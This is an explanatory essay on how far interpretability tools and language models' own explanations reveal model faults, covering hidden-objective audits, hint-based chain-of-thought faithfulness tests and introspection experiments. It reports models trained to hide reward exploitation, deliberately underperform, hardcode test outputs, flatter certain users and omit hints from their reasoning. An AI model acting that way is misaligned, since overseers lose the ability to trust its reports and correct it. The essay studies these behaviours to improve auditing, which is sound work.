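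A heat map can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, so a developer has to choose a tagged image to learn anything about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps that sound and defective networks produced for untagged images. For the plain gradient, the similarity was only 0.37, which is weak by their rule of thumb, so the maps differed. But a developer usually has no sound network for comparison, and a difference on untagged images doesn't show that the fault involves a tag.

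They then asked 200 people to rate models with or without explanations, and warned half of them about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend":

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
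| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were more doubtful about the defective model, but a median of 3 isn't a rejection. Only people who were warned and used TCAV rejected the model. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user supplies. It can test for hospital tags only after someone has thought of them, so it is good for confirming a suspicion but much less useful for forming one.

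*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives some grounds for more optimism than earlier work. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. Even if an explanation contains the necessary information, someone still has to notice it. In Labarta and colleagues' 2026 study, seven of the eight practitioners noticed that written words were misleading the image model, and all eight identified its gender bias. But the researchers had chosen pictures that showed these faults, and they displayed the right answer beside each one. A developer looking for an unsuspected fault would first have to find such pictures.

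Explanations that point to training data have led to some measurable improvements in models. Orgad and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang ranked training examples by their influence on a model, found mislabelled ones and improved the model's accuracy by correcting them. Looking for wrong labels may work better than looking for unknown cues because a person can recognise a wrong label on sight. The heat maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2020 did not help with wrong labels because they looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one.

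### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model's faults can be harder to spot than a tag on an X-ray, especially if the model gives misleading answers when asked about them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and not to reveal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

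Some techniques in that work needed no analysis of the model's internals. One was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant, but it might still reveal it when writing as the user. Another was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a piece of text.

The number of successful teams doesn't show whether internal analysis was necessary. Finding out would require comparing similar teams with different tools, but human auditors are scarce, and they can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. In another experiment that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. This doesn't show that internal analysis would have identified them.

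### Internal analysis against questioning

*AuditBench* makes the comparison using a language model instead of human teams, so the investigation can be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to disclose it, which produced 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always question the model, and in most conditions had one further tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

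| Tool in addition to questioning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. Without the second model to write varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary questioning. Steering models towards honesty made the investigation worse, partly because they often admitted to faults they didn't have.

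Other internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against disclosure. They made little difference when the models had learned from example conversations instead. They did slightly worse than questioning alone on models with the stronger training against disclosure.

The value of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. In one case, some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user asked about specific laws. On one such model, questioning alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. The best internal tool, which describes activations in words, succeeded in 14. But two of the outside tools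 with prompts from a second model succeeded in 15, so a developer who had already tried these would have gained little from the autoencoder.

Sometimes the investigator had the right clue but didn't follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to narrow this gap. Their results therefore show how useful the tools were to this investigator, not the most the tools can reveal.

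The success rates also come from a lenient test, in which an investigation with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success and the investigator knows that there is a behaviour to find. A developer checking an ordinary model would have to decide which of the ten guesses to pursue, if any.

### How the planted fault affects the result

To measure how often a tool finds faults, developers must know which faults are there, so researchers plant them. The results may depend on how the faults were planted. According to Wang, Bau and Wallace's *How to train your model organism* (2026), *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several training methods to give a small language model harmless quirks, and found that what interpretability tools revealed varied strongly and unpredictably with the method.

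Wang and colleagues tried to explain some of this variation with more realistic faults. They trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An investigator saw ten biased answers from each of 163 such models, questioned the model, and in some conditions used internal tools. It identified the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the investigator's score for the age bias by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

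Questioning worked better the more openly a model's written reasoning used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. When the reasoning was open, an investigator could read what the model wrote, so internal analysis had less to add. A tool that reads words out of the activations revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy after training, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to chat. These are only correlations, but they make it risky to assume that a tool will find faults that arise in ordinary training as often as it finds planted ones.

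Developers have also used internal analysis to audit models they release. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations in a safety audit of Claude among the field's concrete and tested uses. A system card, a developer's published report on a model's testing, can show what such an analysis contributed only if it also describes what questioning had found without it and whether changing the activations had changed the behaviour. Outsiders can rarely repeat the analysis. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) noted that external auditors examining models before release could generally only question them.

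### Why finding nothing proves little

If an audit finds no fault, the model may be sound or the audit may have missed something. Suppose that before the audit a model has a probability $p$ of containing a serious fault, that the audit finds such a fault with probability $d$, and that it never raises a false alarm. Then

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

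If a model has a 50% chance of having a fault, a clean result from the best tool in *AuditBench*, which had a 58% success rate, lowers that chance to about 30%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and a clean result at that rate would lower it only to about 44%.

Repeating the audit may not help much, because a method that cannot reveal a particular fault will miss it every time. Repetition helps when each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault; if that chance were 50%, five audits would all miss it only about 3% of the time. One behaviour in *AuditBench* was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find it, but having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.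 Developers therefore gain more from adding a different method than from repeating the same one.

Nobody knows $d$ for real faults, and it could be much lower than for planted ones. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural tests cannot be relied on to catch a model that behaves well in training and testing while pursuing other aims. This is a good reason to look inside models, but they also say it is unclear whether current methods for doing so are good enough. An audit that combined both kinds of method could still miss such a fault.

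Failing to find a fault is much better evidence of its absence when the developer is looking for that particular fault and can test for it thoroughly. After repairing the loan model, the bank could run it with savings at every whole number from 20 to 40 and check that the score never falls as savings rise. Because the model's terms don't interact, those 21 runs would be good evidence that the savings penalty was gone for every applicant, but they wouldn't test how the model treats income.

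## What language models' explanations of their own answers are worth

Suppose the bank in the invented loan example replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer can ask this model why it refused an applicant, which was impossible with the formula. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or it may explain its answer afterwards if the officer asks. A developer may also ask it to report on its internal state, for example whether it detects anything unusual. These three kinds of text can look much alike, but each would have to meet a different standard to be faithful.

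| Text | It is faithful if | Researchers test this by |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | the considerations in it led to the answer | changing the input or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes |
| Explanation after the answer | the answer depended on the factors it cites | changing those factors, or having someone use the explanation to predict other answers |
| Report on an internal state | the model is in that state and would otherwise have reported something else | altering the activations and seeing whether the report changes |

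A language model reads its own text as it continues writing, so reasoning written before an answer can affect it, but an explanation written afterwards can't. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers it unlikely that self-explanations come from genuine introspection. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the person asking may get an explanation of a different answer from the one the model would have given if it hadn't been asked to explain.

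### The hint test

Most of the evidence about written reasoning comes from a kind of test that Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. They added a cue to a question, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models often followed the cue while giving reasons that never mentioned it. The test now usually goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
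2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. In the bank's case, the hint might be a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. Suppose the model approves 60 applications without the note and refuses 20 of them with it. If its reasoning mentions the note in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%. In the other 15, it might cite a missed payment, which was in the application both times.

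Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a few of the 20 might have switched even without the note. For those, saying nothing about the note would be correct. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that researchers shouldn't treat single runs as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence that reasoning is faithful. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

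In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters, including several released around the start of 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones. Young also scored the cases by searching for keywords and passing the unclear ones to a panel of three other models.

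| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

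By Claude's judgements, models were least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. The professor hint ranked second-lowest for openness by those judgements but highest by the keyword search. The search accepted any mention of what the professor believed, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore pass the keyword search but fail Claude's test.

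Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed. I would not conclude from the higher figures that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

Many users see only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. But the prompt told models to select exactly one option, so some answers may have left out the hint because they contained almost no explanation. Either way, a loan officer who saw only the answer would not have learned about the manager's note.

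### Whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test does not distinguish incomplete reasoning from false reasoning. Any readable account of a network leaves things out, and reasoning that omits the hint may still correctly describe other factors that led to the answer.

Researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test in three small models and tested it in other ways. In one test, they replaced all of the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. With Llama 3.2 3B, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. So the reasoning often affected the answer, even though it didn't mention the hint.

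Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. A model that leaves out the hint only because it can't include everything might mention it in another attempt. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or marked by black squares.

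The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each passage of reasoning has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 independent passages does is 89%. A loan officer reads one passage, and on these figures it would usually leave out the professor.

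Their last argument seems the strongest. They found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The manager's note might cause the reasoning to focus on the missed payment, and that focus might lead to a refusal. The text would then have helped to produce the refusal, not merely rationalised it. But the officer still wouldn't know why the missed payment had become so important. Whether the omission matters depends on what the officer wants to know, and someone checking for improper influence would need to know about the note.

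### When the model needs its reasoning

Written reasoning ought to reveal more when a model can't get the answer without it. A model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down the intermediate results, which a reader can check. If it can multiply them in one step, the results it writes down need not show how it got the answer.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested how much language models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and removing it altogether. They counted reasoning as post hoc if the answer stayed the same without it. The results varied considerably between tasks. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, answers depended more on the reasoning as models grew to 13 billion parameters, and less in models larger than that. This would be expected if the largest models could often reach the same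 answer without the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points to a confound in the test. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning will give the same answer with it, so its reasoning can look post hoc just because the model is accurate. There is also only indirect evidence that reasoning is more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. This evidence shows that the answer depends on the text, but a reader might still misunderstand how the text affects the answer.

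Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning can be very informative to someone monitoring it for misconduct, even if the reasoning isn't entirely faithful, because the model may write down what it intends to do. Researchers call the usefulness of reasoning for this purpose monitorability, and it varies sharply between families of models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

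### How training can reward silence

Models may leave things out partly because of how developers train them. A reward model, which stands in for a human judge, scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model reads only the text, it can penalise an answer that admits to breaking an instruction but can't tell when an answer breaks one silently.

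Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematical problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. A reward model then chose the best of several answers. Choosing the best of 16 answers instead of taking a single one raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of answers that disclosed using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

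The benefit of having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points, so some of that gain must have come from the reward model choosing better mathematics, not from copying. The second experiment, in which Llama had to fill in a missing pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions, is clearer. Choosing by reward raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose too, but only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

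Their remedy gives the reward model the information it lacks. They run each problem again with the solution replaced by an unrelated one. If the answer changes, they tell the reward model that the original answer depended on the forbidden material. This made misleading explanations less common in both experiments. But the method requires someone to know in advance which part of the input to replace, which is easy for a planted solution and much harder for whatever influences an ordinary answer.

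### Predicting a model from what it says about itself

An incomplete explanation could still help people infer what a model will do in other cases. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed testing explanations for this property, which they called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. The researchers found that the expectations people drew from explanations were often wrong, and that plausible explanations were no more reliable than implausible ones.

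Newer models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. If $a$ is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}.$$

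An explanation's normalised gain is the share of error it removes. For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the normalised gain was between 11% and 37%.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

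The gains also don't show that models know much about themselves. Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with other models'. Across the five families, explanations from other families gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of the value therefore seems to come from what any capable model would say in defence of the answer. The small remainder suggests that models have some access to information that outsiders lack.

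These predictors were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. After they saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Some participants abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer.

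Among language models doing the same task, weak predictors gained about 30 points and strong ones 15. Reasoning written before the answer helped them no more than an explanation written afterwards. Reasoning can influence the answer, but that seems to give it no advantage for prediction, at least on these yes-or-no questions.

How much an explanation helps people predict a model's output also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. To predict a medical suggestion, people need to know what the model has learned about medicine, and an explanation of one case reveals only a little of that.

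Researchers choose the follow-up questions in all these experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) started instead from odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's parameters caused the mistake, which appeared only once in 30 attempts after an automated investigator changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

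They then trained models to predict whether an edit like this would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases and on a hint test that was not used in training. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results, which is disappointing because such explanations could reveal causes nobody had thought of. A prediction about a particular edit is much less useful, since anyone who can ask the model for it can usually make the edit and see what happens.

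Success on hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 points on hint tests but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

### What models notice about their own activations

Researchers can test a model's report on its internal state only if they know what that state is. In experiments first reported in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey created a known state by adding the pattern for a word such as "bread" to a Claude model's activations. Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

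Steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread, so it may say it is thinking of bread without having detected anything. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model, before writing the word, said it had noticed something. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did this and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without steering, the Claude models in public use never claimed to detect a thought. Steering also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions where the answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

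Another experiment is closer to asking a model why it said something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had added the pattern for bread to its earlier activations, it called the word intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its past activations and not just on the text, so someone who altered the activations could make the account false.

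Lindsey stresses that models usually fail and may make up the rest of what they report, such as how a thought feels. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, think even the successes involve less than they seem to. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses would probably resemble that concept, but they didn't. It seems to notice that something is odd and then guess what it is.

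The answers to the control questions are also a reason for caution. At some layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one injection strength. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that some of the detection is real.

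*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports both parts of this reading. In Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injection and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms. Detection was also more than a push towards "yes", which should become a push towards "no" when the pattern causing it is reversed. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between their patterns triggered detection in both directions. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. Models may also be able to report more than they usually do. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false claims from 0% to 7.3%.

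A model that could always detect when a concept had been injected into it still might not be able to explain a loan refusal. A loan officer wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and noticing something unusual doesn't identify a cause. People also don't normally inject concepts into a model while it reads loan applications, so it is unclear how far these abilities extend to ordinary decisions.

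### What to do with a model's own explanation

If the reasoning mentions the manager's note recommending refusal, the bank should test the note's influence by removing it, running the application again several times and seeing whether the recommendation changes. As with a feature attribution, the text only raises a suspicion, and the evidence comes from the repeated runs. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the bank has learned very little about whether the note mattered, and should still run the test if it has reason to worry.

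An auditor can use written reasoning to decide which of thousands of decisions to check first, because even incomplete reasoning sometimes reveals a problem. How useful the reasoning is for this depends on how the bank trains the model. If the bank rewards reasoning for looking fair, the model may produce fair-looking reasoning while still making unfair decisions, as happened with the pronouns. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative therefore has grounds not to reward how it looks.

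A model's explanation of its own answer can't replace the account that the Court of Justice requires, which must describe the procedure the company actually applied. The applicant can't check whether the factors the model cites change the recommendation, so the bank could send the explanation only after confirming that they do.
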